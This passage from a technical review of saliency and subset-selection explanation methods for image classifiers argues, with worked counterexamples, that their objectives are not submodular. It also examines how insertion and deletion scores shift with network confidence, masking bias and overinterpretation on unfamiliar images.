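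But the regions are not small. With 25 regions, each covers 4 per cent of a bird photograph, so adding one changes about 2,000 pixels from black to their true colours. If each region added nothing, the masked image could never recover its target score. Submodularity also concerns which of two gains is larger, and showing that they are approximately equal does not settle that. Chen and colleagues then assume, in their argument for monotonicity, that the confidence effect they had set to zero is positive.

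The approximation leaves out increasing returns, which occur in the gull example because the two halves of the water duplicate each other. The collaboration score is 0.18 for the empty set, since the full photograph has a consistency of 0.82. It is 0.24 for the right half of the water, 0.25 for the left half and 0.58 for both. The right half therefore adds 0.06 to the empty set but 0.33 once the left half is included.

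The argument for effectiveness, the sum of each selected region's distance to its nearest selected neighbour, fails for another reason. A new region $a$ adds its own nearest-neighbour distance to the sum, but it may also shorten the distances of regions already in the set. Chen and colleagues claim that $a$ shortens them at least as much in a larger set, because there are more regions it could be close to. They overlook that those regions may already have a close neighbour in the larger set, in which case $a$ shortens their distances less.

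Suppose $x$, $z$ and $a$ are three pieces of water, each at a distance of 0.1 from the other two, and $y$ is the gull's head, at a distance of 1 from all three.

| Set | Nearest-neighbour distances | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| $\{x,y\}$ | 1 + 1 | 2.0 |
| $\{x,y,a\}$ | 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 | 1.2 |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 | 1.2 |
| $\{x,y,z,a\}$ | 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 1.3 |

Adding $a$ to $\{x,y\}$ changes effectiveness by −0.8, so the score is not monotone. Adding $a$ to the larger set $\{x,y,z\}$ changes it by +0.1, so the score is not submodular either. The changes differ because $a$ cuts the distance for $x$ from 1 to 0.1 in the smaller set, whereas $z$ has already done so in the larger one. SMDL's cosine distance gives these values when the three water vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.9 and the head's vector is at right angles to all three.

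The other three scores do not necessarily make up for this. In the gull table, adding the right water to the left water and head lowers SMDL's total from 2.79 to 2.66, a gain of −0.13. Adding it to the larger set of left water, head and body raises the total from 2.87 to 3.00, a gain of +0.13. The complete objective therefore fails both conditions too. The scores are invented, but the formulas allow them.

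The effectiveness formula is a known measure of diversity, listed as "remote-pseudoforest" in *Improved Diversity Maximization Algorithms for Matching and Pseudoforest* (Mahabadi and Narayanan, 2023). Algorithms can get within a constant factor of its maximum, but they use linear or dynamic programming rather than greedy search. These results also assume a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which cosine distance does not. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two shorter distances are 0.29 each, so they add up to less than the third, which is 1.

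A different diversity score would meet the theorem's conditions. *Adaptive Greedy Frame Selection for Long Video Understanding* (2026) selects video frames using a coverage score, which is the average similarity between each frame in the video and its closest selected frame. This average includes all frames, whereas SMDL's sum includes only the selected regions. Adding a frame therefore never lowers coverage, and the gain from adding it never increases as the selection grows. If similarity is one minus distance, adding $a$ in the water example raises coverage by 0.025 in both cases. Replacing effectiveness with coverage would fix that part of SMDL's objective, but not the three scores that depend on a network's response to masked images.

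### Why a two-sided objective cannot be submodular

Gu and colleagues found a more general obstacle in their 2026 PhaseWin paper. Let $G(X)$ be the target response when only the regions in $X$ are visible, and let $U$ be the set of all regions. Many of these searches reward a set both for restoring the response and for destroying it when removed:

$$F(X)=G(X)+G(U)-G(U\setminus X)$$

If we add the value of a set to the value of its complement, everything cancels except a constant:

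$$F(X)+F(U\setminus X)=2G(U)$$

Now suppose that $F$ is submodular. An equivalent definition is that $F(A)+F(B)\ge F(A\cup B)+F(A\cap B)$ for all sets $A$ and $B$. Apply this to the complements of $A$ and $B$, and use the identity to replace each complement's value by the constant minus the value of the original set. All the signs flip, and the result is

$$F(A)+F(B)\ \le\ F(A\cup B)+F(A\cap B)$$

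Both inequalities can hold only if the two sides are always equal. $F$ is then additive, meaning every region has a fixed value whatever else is visible. Greedy search would find the best set, but scoring each region once and sorting the list would also find it.

The identity also means that a region adds as much to a set $S$ as to the set of all other regions outside $S$. Diminishing returns at the start of the search therefore imply increasing returns at the end. With consistency and collaboration alone, the right water adds 0.50 to the empty set and 0.37 to the left water. It adds 0.37 to the head and body, and 0.50 when the left water is also included.

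The result applies to VPS, whose clue and collaboration scores have this form, although Chen and colleagues present the sum of these scores as submodular. It also applies to the sum of SMDL's consistency and collaboration scores at their default equal weights. It does not cover SMDL's full objective, because the confidence and effectiveness scores lack the symmetry. The case against that objective rests on the water example. Gupta and colleagues' detector objective adds their confidence score to the two VPS scores. The total would be submodular only if confidence had strong diminishing returns wherever the VPS scores have increasing returns, and nothing in the definition of confidence ensures this.

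Gu and colleagues count LIMA among the methods with a symmetric objective, but with LIMA's published weights of 20 for consistency and 5 for collaboration, the values of a set and its complement add up to $10+15\,(G(X)+G(U\setminus X))$, which is not constant. The symmetry argument therefore does not rule out a submodular LIMA objective. The objective would still be submodular only for a suitable response $G$, and Gu and colleagues argue that the responses of real models are not suitable, because some regions duplicate one another while others are informative only together.

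They also describe a simple test. If an objective is monotone and submodular, the gains in a greedy run never increase from one step to the next. The gull run fails this test, since its last two gains are 0.08 and 0.13. On one sample image, Gu and colleagues found a roughly concave insertion curve for Grounding DINO, with some violations, and a strongly convex one for Florence-2. These curves are only suggestive, because they plot $G$ while the search maximises $F$, and the test is strict only when the two are the same.

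### What remains without the theorem

Greedy search can work well without a guarantee. On 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, Gu and colleagues measured an insertion AUC of 0.8239 for greedy search with CLIP ViT-L/14, against 0.6755 for HSIC, the best method that does not search. With ResNet-101, the scores were 0.7926 and 0.6128. They attribute the difference to greedy search taking the largest gain available at each step, because early gains raise insertion AUC more than later ones.

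These comparisons show that greedy search outperforms the alternatives, but not how close it comes to the optimum. One could measure that gap on images divided into only a few regions. Ten regions have 1,024 subsets, and the complement of each subset is also among them, so scoring them all takes 1,024 runs of the feature network. An ordinary SMDL search with 25 regions takes 650. The scores would be enough to find the best ordering exactly.

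Several of the researchers have withdrawn the original claim. The five researchers who wrote SMDL also co-wrote LIMA (Chen and colleagues), which no longer assumes that its objective is submodular or monotone. LIMA allows for regions that reinforce one another and for regions that do harm. The first version of PhaseWin (Gu and colleagues) relied on a "submodular hypothesis", which the 2026 version abandons. Jiao and colleagues describe their search as inspired by submodular optimisation but do not rely on a formal guarantee. They expect approximately diminishing returns to be enough in practice.

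#### A bound based on blocks of regions

Gu and colleagues replace submodularity with the assumption that the regions fall into semantic blocks, such as the water or the bird. The first region from a block brings a large gain, and later regions from the same block add only a small residual. The gains from adding new blocks must also diminish. Under these and some further conditions, PhaseWin is guaranteed close to 63 per cent of the optimal score, the standard greedy bound under submodularity, minus an allowance for the residuals.

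This assumption conflicts with the symmetry of the objective. If a block has at least two regions, adding one of them to the empty set opens the block and brings a large gain. By the complement identity, adding the same region last must bring exactly the same gain. But by then another region has already opened the block, so the gain should be a small residual. This is a contradiction if residuals are always smaller than the gain from a new block, as Gu and colleagues require for PhaseWin's approximate search.

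For the equal-weight objective, the assumptions can therefore hold only if every block contains a single region. The objective is then nearly additive, and there are as many blocks as regions, so the bound on PhaseWin's computation becomes quadratic again. This theory does not explain PhaseWin's measured results, though they remain valid.

Gu and colleagues also had to assume that $F$ and $G$ rise and fall together, and they show why with an extreme case. If a response is always the same for a set and its complement, $F$ has the same value for every set. The search then has no basis for choosing one set over another, even though some orderings are far better than others for $G$.

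#### Weak submodularity

A weaker guarantee is available for objectives that are only somewhat short of submodular. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measured the shortfall with the submodularity ratio

$$\gamma=\min_{L,\,S}\ \frac{\sum_{x\in S}\left[F(L\cup\{x\})-F(L)\right]}{F(L\cup S)-F(L)}$$

where $L$ and $S$ are sets with no region in common, up to some maximum size. The ratio compares what the regions of $S$ add separately with what they add together. It is at least 1 for a submodular function and falls when regions are worth more in combination. For choosing variables in linear regression, Das and Kempe proved that greedy search reaches at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the optimum. That is 63 per cent for $\gamma=1$, 39 per cent for $\gamma=0.5$ and 10 per cent for $\gamma=0.1$.

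With the gull's consistency and collaboration scores, starting from the head and body, adding either half of the water alone gains 0.40 or 0.37, while adding both gains 0.90. The ratio $\gamma$ is therefore at most 0.86, and the guarantee at most 57 per cent. With SMDL's full objective, starting from the left water and head, the right water alone adds −0.13 and the body alone 0.08, while the two together add 0.21. This makes $\gamma$ negative, so including the effectiveness score at full weight removes even the weaker guarantee.

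For a real network, $\gamma$ is very hard to calculate because even 25 regions, with no limit on set size, give $3^{25}$ (about 850 billion) pairs of disjoint sets. Sampling gives only an upper bound on $\gamma$, since the smallest ratio in a sample cannot be lower than the true minimum. *AIM-CoT* (2025), which selects image regions to help a vision-language model reason, used sampled gains to argue that its objective is nearly submodular. A similar test could show how often SMDL's objective violates diminishing returns, but it could not prove a guarantee.

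*Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) gives a condition under which $\gamma$ is positive, which avoids checking every pair. The set function must come from fitting a model, and the model's fit must curve downwards enough, but not too sharply, as its coefficients vary. Regression models can meet this condition, but nothing guarantees that a deep network's response to blacked-out regions does. *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) applied weak submodularity to explaining image classifiers seven years before SMDL, so a theory with weaker assumptions was already available.

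### Does submodularity prevent redundancy?

Gupta and colleagues write that submodular formulations encourage diversity, and expect their search to select diverse regions. Diversity would not be guaranteed even if their objectives were submodular. An additive objective is submodular, but under it the second half of a patch of water adds the same amount to the score whether or not the first half has been selected.

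Diminishing returns mean that a region adds no more later in the search than it would have added earlier, but greedy search picks whichever region adds the most now. If the gain from the second half of the water has dropped from 0.50 to 0.30 but the head adds only 0.20, the search still picks the water. An objective therefore discourages duplicates only if their gains fall below those of other regions, as they do under coverage when two frames are almost identical.

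In the gull run, only the effectiveness score kept SMDL from choosing the duplicate half of the water second. Gupta and colleagues use that score unchanged for classifiers and omit it for detectors. In the water example, adding the first duplicate lowers effectiveness by 0.8, but adding the next raises it by 0.1. A region unlike any of those selected would still score higher than another copy, but once the set contains one duplicate, effectiveness no longer penalises further copies.

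## How much do explanations degrade on unfamiliar images?

Greedy search doesn't guarantee good explanations, so their quality has to be measured. Gupta and colleagues did this on unfamiliar images for a bird classifier and an object detector. Insertion scores fell in every comparison, by 28 to 88 per cent. But the networks were probably less confident on these images, and lower confidence reduces the insertion score of even a perfect explanation.

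### Results for the existing methods

The bird experiment compares CUB with NABirds, the non-animal part of CIFAR-100, and altered CUB photographs. Each cell gives the insertion AUC followed by the deletion AUC.

| Photographs | HSIC heat map, no search | SMDL, heat-map grid | SMDL, SEEDS | SMDL, SLICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.6843 / 0.0647 | 0.6832 / 0.0321 | 0.6656 / 0.0241 | 0.7251 / 0.0272 |
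| NABirds | 0.3723 / 0.0342 | 0.4103 / 0.0239 | 0.4495 / 0.0159 | 0.5232 / 0.0170 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1045 / 0.0447 | 0.1299 / 0.0442 | 0.3223 / 0.0297 | 0.3109 / 0.0256 |
| Altered CUB | 0.1423 / 0.0245 | 0.1612 / 0.0191 | 0.3203 / 0.0167 | 0.3682 / 0.0176 |

On the heat-map grid, SMDL's insertion score falls by 40 per cent on NABirds, 81 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 76 per cent on the altered photographs. With SLICO superpixels it falls by 28, 57 and 49 per cent, in the same order. Gupta and colleagues write that insertion and deletion scores drop by "up to 40%", which matches the grid result on NABirds, the mildest of the three shifts. SMDL's insertion score falls by more than 40 per cent in six of nine cases.

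The plain heat map loses even more, at 46, 85 and 79 per cent. Searching over the grid adds nothing to the heat map's insertion score on CUB, but it adds 10 to 24 per cent on the three unfamiliar sets. The table is therefore no evidence that subset selection is more fragile than the method it builds on. One weakness of this comparison is that Gupta and colleagues may have reused the heat map's CUB score from the SMDL paper. Both scores are 0.6843, but in the SMDL paper the search raised it to 0.7262. Gupta and colleagues also give no error bars, and no sample sizes for the unfamiliar sets.

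The choice of partition matters more as the images become less familiar. The gap between the best and worst partition is 0.06 on CUB, 0.11 on NABirds, 0.19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.21 on the altered photographs.

For object detection, Gupta and colleagues used VPS with Grounding DINO. They used COCO as the familiar set and a version of it with random blurs, rotations and other distortions as the unfamiliar set. A detector's insertion score depends on both the class score and the position of the box.

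| Photographs | VPS, SEEDS | VPS, SLICO |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.2878 / 0.0593 | 0.3512 / 0.0725 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0688 / 0.0319 | 0.0857 / 0.0276 |
| iNaturalist | 0.0880 / 0.0035 | 0.0954 / 0.0349 |
| Altered COCO | 0.0673 / 0.0288 | 0.0439 / 0.0300 |

These insertion scores fall by 69 to 88 per cent. Chen and colleagues also define separate curves for the class score and the box position, which could show whether the detector failed to classify the object or to locate it, but Gupta and colleagues report only one pair of scores. The deletion score of 0.0035 on iNaturalist is a tenth of the SLICO score on the same dataset and may be a misprint.

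The COCO baseline is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues measured an insertion AUC of 0.5459 for VPS with the same detector on COCO, about 0.19 above the better COCO figure here. Differences in the partition or the choice of photographs could explain this gap, but it is not much smaller than the 0.27 fall from COCO to CIFAR-100. Grounding DINO is also an open-set detector, built to find kinds of objects outside any fixed list, so iNaturalist may be more familiar to it than peppers are to a bird classifier.

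### Why both scores can fall together

Deletion AUC also fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons in the two tables. The exceptions are SMDL on CIFAR-100 with the grid and with SEEDS. Lower deletion scores are better, so when both scores fall, the explanation is worse by insertion but better by deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* recommends deletion over insertion because, it argues, spread-out heat maps score better on insertion. Following that recommendation would mean concluding that explanations mostly improve on unfamiliar images.

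A simpler reading is that both scores rise and fall with the network's confidence. Suppose the classifier gives its predicted species a probability of 0.9 for one photograph, 0.4 for another and practically zero for a blank canvas. In both photographs, the first region restores half of the full-image probability, the first two restore 80 per cent and the first three 90 per cent. Removing the same regions in turn leaves 40, 20 and 10 per cent. The two orderings are equally good, but their scores differ because the network is more confident about the first photograph.

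| Regions revealed or removed | Insertion, 0.9 | Deletion, 0.9 | Insertion, 0.4 | Deletion, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| **AUC** | **0.61** | **0.27** | **0.27** | **0.12** |

Both scores are 56 per cent lower for the second photograph. Insertion therefore appears much worse and deletion much better, although the explanation has not changed.

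Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, found this pattern in real networks. They compared ordinary image classifiers with versions trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are much less confident. For ResNet-50, average confidence was 0.89 in the ordinary version and 0.56 in the resistant one. Over nine attribution methods, the ordinary networks scored better on insertion and the resistant ones on deletion. Across ten networks, the rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion score was 0.88, and for individual images it was 0.78. For a photograph of a pay phone, two networks produced similar heat maps, yet one scored better on insertion and the other on deletion. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using these scores to compare models whose confidence differs. They varied the network and kept the images fixed,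 whereas Gupta and colleagues did the opposite, but confidence affects the scores through the same arithmetic in both studies.

### Dividing by the full-image probability

The obvious correction is to divide the whole curve by the probability $p(x)$ that the network gives the target on the full image:

$$\mathrm{nAUC}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{p(x)}$$

In the example, both photographs now score 0.675 on insertion and 0.30 on deletion. *IDGI* (2023), which proposes a refinement of gradient-based attribution, reports insertion with and without this division. For the network DenseNet-201, dividing raised the scores of seven attribution methods by 8 or 9 per cent and left their ranking unchanged. The correction matters much more when confidence differs between datasets than when every method explains the same confident network on the same images.

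Subtraction is less effective. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* reports the full-image probability minus the deletion AUC, because each of its models starts from a different probability. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) derives the same quantity as an equivalent form of the deletion score. The two are equivalent for a single image, where the full-image probability is constant, but they can rank explanations differently across images. In the example, subtraction gives 0.63 for the confident photograph and 0.28 for the other, so the second explanation, which looked better on raw deletion, now looks worse.

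Dividing by the full image's score also causes problems. A masked image can score higher than the full one if the hidden regions were evidence against the target, and the normalised curve then rises above 1. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) normalises its curves this way and notes the effect, which is likely to be common when the network is unsure or wrong. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* tested explanations of altered images only where the classification was correct, partly because the target probability of a misclassified image may increase when the image changes.

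Another problem is that the blank canvas's probability is not exactly zero. In the gull example from the first section, explanation A had an insertion AUC of 0.68, with a probability of 0.04 for the blank canvas and 0.92 for the full photograph. Dividing the AUC by the full photograph's probability gives 0.74. If the full photograph reached only 0.10 and the curve kept its shape between the two end points, the AUC would be 0.084 and division would give 0.84, so the image with the less confident prediction would seem to have the better explanation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead rescales curves by their minimum and maximum, which gives 0.73 in both cases. But this rescaling makes a curve that climbs from 0.040 to 0.041 look as good as one that climbs to 0.92, even though the regions hardly affect the output in the first case.

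Lower confidence also does not shrink an insertion curve evenly. Let $m$ be the target's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The softmax probability is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which flattens out near 1. Suppose the blank canvas has $m=-3$ and one region supplies 80 per cent of the rise in $m$ to its full-image value. If the full image has $m=2.2$, a probability of 0.90, the region alone restores 85 per cent of the full-image probability. If the full image has $m=-0.4$, a probability of 0.40, the region restores only 71 per cent. The normalised insertion score therefore drops even though the region's share of the evidence is the same.

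Gupta and colleagues do not report full-image probabilities, so nobody can apply the division to their results, but the bird table allows a rough check. If its columns used the same network and photographs, each dataset has a single average confidence. If only confidence changed and the curves shrank evenly, every SMDL score on a dataset should be roughly the same fraction of its CUB value.

| Partition | NABirds, insertion | NABirds, deletion | CIFAR-100, insertion | CIFAR-100, deletion | Altered CUB, insertion | Altered CUB, deletion |
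|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-map grid | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 1.38 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SEEDS | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 1.23 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| SLICO | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

On NABirds, all six fractions lie between 0.60 and 0.74, about what a one-third drop in confidence would produce. The comparison that matches the "up to 40%" figure is therefore weak evidence that the explanations themselves got worse.

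On CIFAR-100 and the altered photographs, the insertion score falls by a larger proportion than the deletion score, and the grid keeps about half as large a share of its insertion score as the superpixels do. Lower confidence alone should not cause these differences. The uneven shrinking of the curves and the blank-canvas probability could explain some of the gap between insertion and deletion, but hardly any of the gap between the grid and the superpixels, since both divide the same photographs. Something besides confidence probably deteriorated on these two sets, most clearly for the regions built from a heat map. Checking this properly would take one extra run of the network per photograph.

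### What is there to explain about a pepper?

For a picture of a sweet pepper, the insertion curve tracks the probability of the bird species that the network predicted. The red skin, the curved outline or something in the background might have led the network to favour "cardinal", say, over the other 199 species. An engineer could learn from any of these what the network relies on, such as colour or texture.

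*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) suggests that wrong answers are not inherently harder to explain. It tested eight attribution methods on a vision-language model that answered questions about images. Insertion scores ranged from 0.493 to 0.603 when the answer was correct and from 0.509 to 0.591 when it was wrong. The low scores on CIFAR-100 therefore need a cause other than every prediction being wrong. One possible cause is image quality. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a network with a normal input size receives them enlarged and blurred, which means this complementary shift also includes a transformed one.

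In their visual comparison, Gupta and colleagues favour the selection that concentrates on the pepper over one that includes fragments of background. This preference reflects the expectation, stated in their introduction, that a model predicting "Cat" should consistently highlight features such as ears and whiskers, even when the input is a dog. That would be reasonable to expect of the model, but not of an explanation. If the network called the dog a cat because of the sofa it was lying on, a faithful explanation has to select the sofa. A method that selected the ears regardless would hide the error that someone might want to find.

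The same output can also have different causes on different inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows this for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. Its example is the model $f(x)=x_1+x_2$. At first $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and then the ranges swap. The inputs (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) both give an output of 2, but $x_2$ contributes more in the first case and $x_1$ in the second, so the same explanation would be wrong for one of them. A "Cat" prediction may likewise rest on whiskers in one photograph and on fur in another.

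### Redundancy and instability

Gupta and colleagues also describe the explanations as redundant and unstable, but they support this with a few pictures and no measurements. They could easily have quantified redundancy, for instance as the average similarity between the selected regions' feature vectors. To measure stability, they could have mapped the regions selected on the altered CUB photographs back onto the clean originals and counted how many stayed the same. The AUC scores measure neither property. For example, two runs could select completely different regions and still restore the target probability equally fast.

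Several studies have measured how much heat maps change when the image is altered. *CAMEO* (2026) added slight random noise to 3,000 photographs of skin conditions and used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, to compare the Grad-CAM maps before and after. The average SSIM was 0.758, and a quarter of the photographs scored below 0.7. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) compared gradient-based maps of clean and noisy chest X-rays and found a cosine similarity of 0.530 for a conventionally trained network. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), heat maps for mammograms fluctuated noticeably under subtle image changes, while the model's accuracy remained stable.

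Noise can also disturb the ranking of pixels, and a ranking is closer to what a subset search produces. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studied detectors of AI-generated pictures and found that slight noise reordered the pixels almost arbitrarily for three gradient-based methods. Control maps that ignored the image were perfectly stable. These studies show that heat maps are often unstable under small changes, even on ordinary images. They do not show whether ordered lists of regions are also unstable, or whether a larger shift makes the problem worse.

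### Independent measurements under shift

The closest precedent for the bird experiment is *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues used about 11,000 camera-trap photographs of wildlife from four locations, training a ResNet-50 on three locations at a time and testing it on the fourth. To make models comparable, they scaled the correct class's score on the full image to 1 before computing insertion. Grad-CAM's average insertion score was 0.778 at familiar locations and 0.584 at the unfamiliar one, a fall of 25 per cent.

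That fall remains after correcting for confidence, so it is better evidence than the raw scores on NABirds. However, the network classified only 46 per cent of the photographs from unfamiliar locations correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that explanations can be unreliable even when the prediction is right, but these averages include both right and wrong predictions. The score of a network trained with IRM, a technique meant to make predictions hold across environments, fell less, from 0.612 to 0.520. It was still lower than the standard network's score at both familiar and unfamiliar locations, so a small drop does not imply good explanations.

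The pattern was less regular when the X-rays came from a different hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. The table shows how often the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had marked.

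| Model | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 49% | 54% | 33% |
| Vision transformer | 19% | 37% | 22% |

The transformer's maps agreed better with the radiologists at both new sites, and the convolutional network's did so only at Stanford, so the results don't show the consistent decline one would expect. The hospitals had different mixes of findings, and agreement with radiologists measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

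In Chapagai and colleagues' study, a sensible-looking map at a new site was also weak evidence that the prediction was right. They measured how strongly each map's attribution was concentrated on the chest, and how well this separated correct findings from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. For the convolutional network, the results were 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better at all three sites, with 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the map to an error detector calibrated at the training hospital never improved it by more than 0.011.

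Explanations don't always degrade much on unfamiliar images. *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* tested three attribution methods on normal and overexposed photographs of diseased strawberry plants. On the overexposed photographs, hiding or keeping the highlighted areas still changed the model's confidence broadly as expected.

None of these studies tested a subset-selection method, and only one recent study used the same bird photographs (CUB) under controlled corruption. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) examined three classifiers that first score an image on a list of concepts and then compute the class from those scores alone. They applied ten kinds of corruption, including noise, fog and missing pixels. At the harshest level, the highest-scoring concept changed in 89 to 100 per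 cent of the CUB images, depending on the model, and accuracy fell from 75–78 per cent to 16–29 per cent.

These models use the concept scores to compute their output, so the change in the explanation was a real change in how the model reached its output. If corruption alters an ordinary bird classifier as much, some of the instability on Gupta and colleagues' altered photographs comes from the network rather than the search.

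## Why do the selected regions become redundant and unstable?

Gupta and colleagues attribute the degradation to reliance on confidence-based scoring, a lack of gradient-based uncertainty, and a lack of diversity constraints, but they did not test these causes separately. The lack of gradient-based uncertainty is just the absence of their own remedy. The lack of diversity constraints does not apply to SMDL, whose effectiveness score is designed to discourage similar regions. Other research suggests more specific causes, but most of it studied related attribution methods on in-distribution images.

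### Masking makes any photograph unfamiliar

A search over 25 equal regions begins with masked images that are 96 per cent black. A network that was not trained on images with large black patches may respond to the black area as well as to the visible region, which is called missingness bias.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect by hiding patches of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they blacked out parts of a flatworm picture, the convolutional network ResNet-50 predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Across the dataset, its predictions shifted towards mazes, crosswords and cartons. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were hidden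 first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main reason for the changes.

Changing the fill helped little. The dataset's mean colour and random colours gave similar results to black, and so did hiding superpixels instead of square patches. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove the information, since a person could still roughly recognise the object in a fully blurred photograph. The fill also affects evaluation. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), changing it from black to blur raised one model's deletion AUC from 0.221 to 0.693.

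The type of network made a large difference. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, called tokens, and can process any subset of them. When Jain and colleagues left out the tokens they wanted to hide, their transformer mostly kept its original prediction. It was also much more robust than the ResNet when they blacked out the patches instead.

Masking can bias transformers too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer changing its output from "tumor" to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of a brain scan but leave the tumour visible. They measured the bias as the divergence between the class frequencies with and without masking, where 0 means no shift. It was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with the mean colour and 0.150 when the transformer's attention skipped the hidden patches. A linear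 correction of the network's outputs, fitted separately for each masked fraction, reduced the bias to 0.009. Much of the bias in this model was therefore a regular skew towards certain classes.

A greedy search only compares sets with the same number of regions, so it would return the same order if masking lowered the target score equally for every set of a given size. The order changes only if the effect also depends on the shape or position of the black area. The ResNet's crossword predictions suggest that it does, since a crossword grid resembles the masking pattern.

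Jain and colleagues also showed that the bias makes explanations unstable. They tested LIME, an attribution method that hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the network's responses. They ran it with eight different colours filling the hidden regions and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. For the ResNet, the rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would. The network and the photograph were the same each time, so the method caused the instability. The experiment did not include SMDL or LIMA, but they probably share this weakness because they also depend on responses to filled-in images.

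Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) argue instead, in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, that suppressing features in an image, unlike adding noise, produces samples distributed almost like natural images. But they study methods that average gradients over many altered copies of an image, and their argument is hard to extend to a bird photograph with 24 of its 25 regions blacked out.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how far masked images lie from familiar ones in a network's feature space. In the insertion test, a ResNet-50 got 80 per cent of its score from images that were strongly out of distribution. Greedy search starts from the same nearly empty image, so its first and most influential choices probably also depend on such images. None of the existing fills they tested for masked regions both removed the information and kept the image in distribution.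 With most of these fills, the network confidently predicted some class even when the image contained only the fill. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends filling the gaps with realistic generated content, but Picard and colleagues found that inpainting did not resolve the trade-off between removing information and staying in distribution.

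SMDL is partly protected on familiar photographs because it also scores the regions left over. When the image of the selected regions is 96 per cent black, the image of the remaining regions is only 4 per cent black, so at least one of the two always shows half the photograph or more. With a pepper or a distorted gull, even the nearly complete image is unfamiliar. None of these studies measured masking on unfamiliar photographs, so it is unclear whether the two shifts just add up or make each other worse.

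### Networks can be confident about meaningless fragments

A search for regions that restore the target score may also find fragments that nobody would recognise. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for such fragments in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Their search resembles subset selection but works backwards on single pixels, starting with the full picture and repeatedly masking the pixel whose loss lowers the predicted class's probability least. They gave the last remaining 5 per cent of pixels, about 51 of 1,024, to the same network.

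| Network | Accuracy, full pictures | Accuracy, selected 5% | Accuracy, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Four people who tried to classify such pixel sets got 19 per cent right. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases like this, where a network is highly confident in a class based on pixels in which people see nothing meaningful.

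The larger ImageNet photographs gave similar results. The network Inception v3 needed only 9 per cent of the pixels on average to reach a probability of 0.9. For a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. These were almost as accurate as networks trained on full pictures, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. However, ResNet20 reached 92.5 per cent on full pictures but 94.9 per cent when trained and tested on pixels that ResNet18 had selected, which is about ResNet18's own accuracy. The selected pixels cannot contain more of the picture than the full picture does, so ResNet20 probably learned to infer ResNet18's predictions from the pixels' positions. This objection does not apply to the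 original networks, which had no chance to learn such a code and were still confident.

An SMDL search over 25 regions has much less freedom than a search over single pixels, so overinterpretation should be weaker. But Chen and colleagues found that a few regions can still give the target a higher probability than the whole photograph does. Overinterpretation could therefore explain the background fragments that Gupta and colleagues object to on unfamiliar birds, in which case selecting those fragments is faithful to the model.

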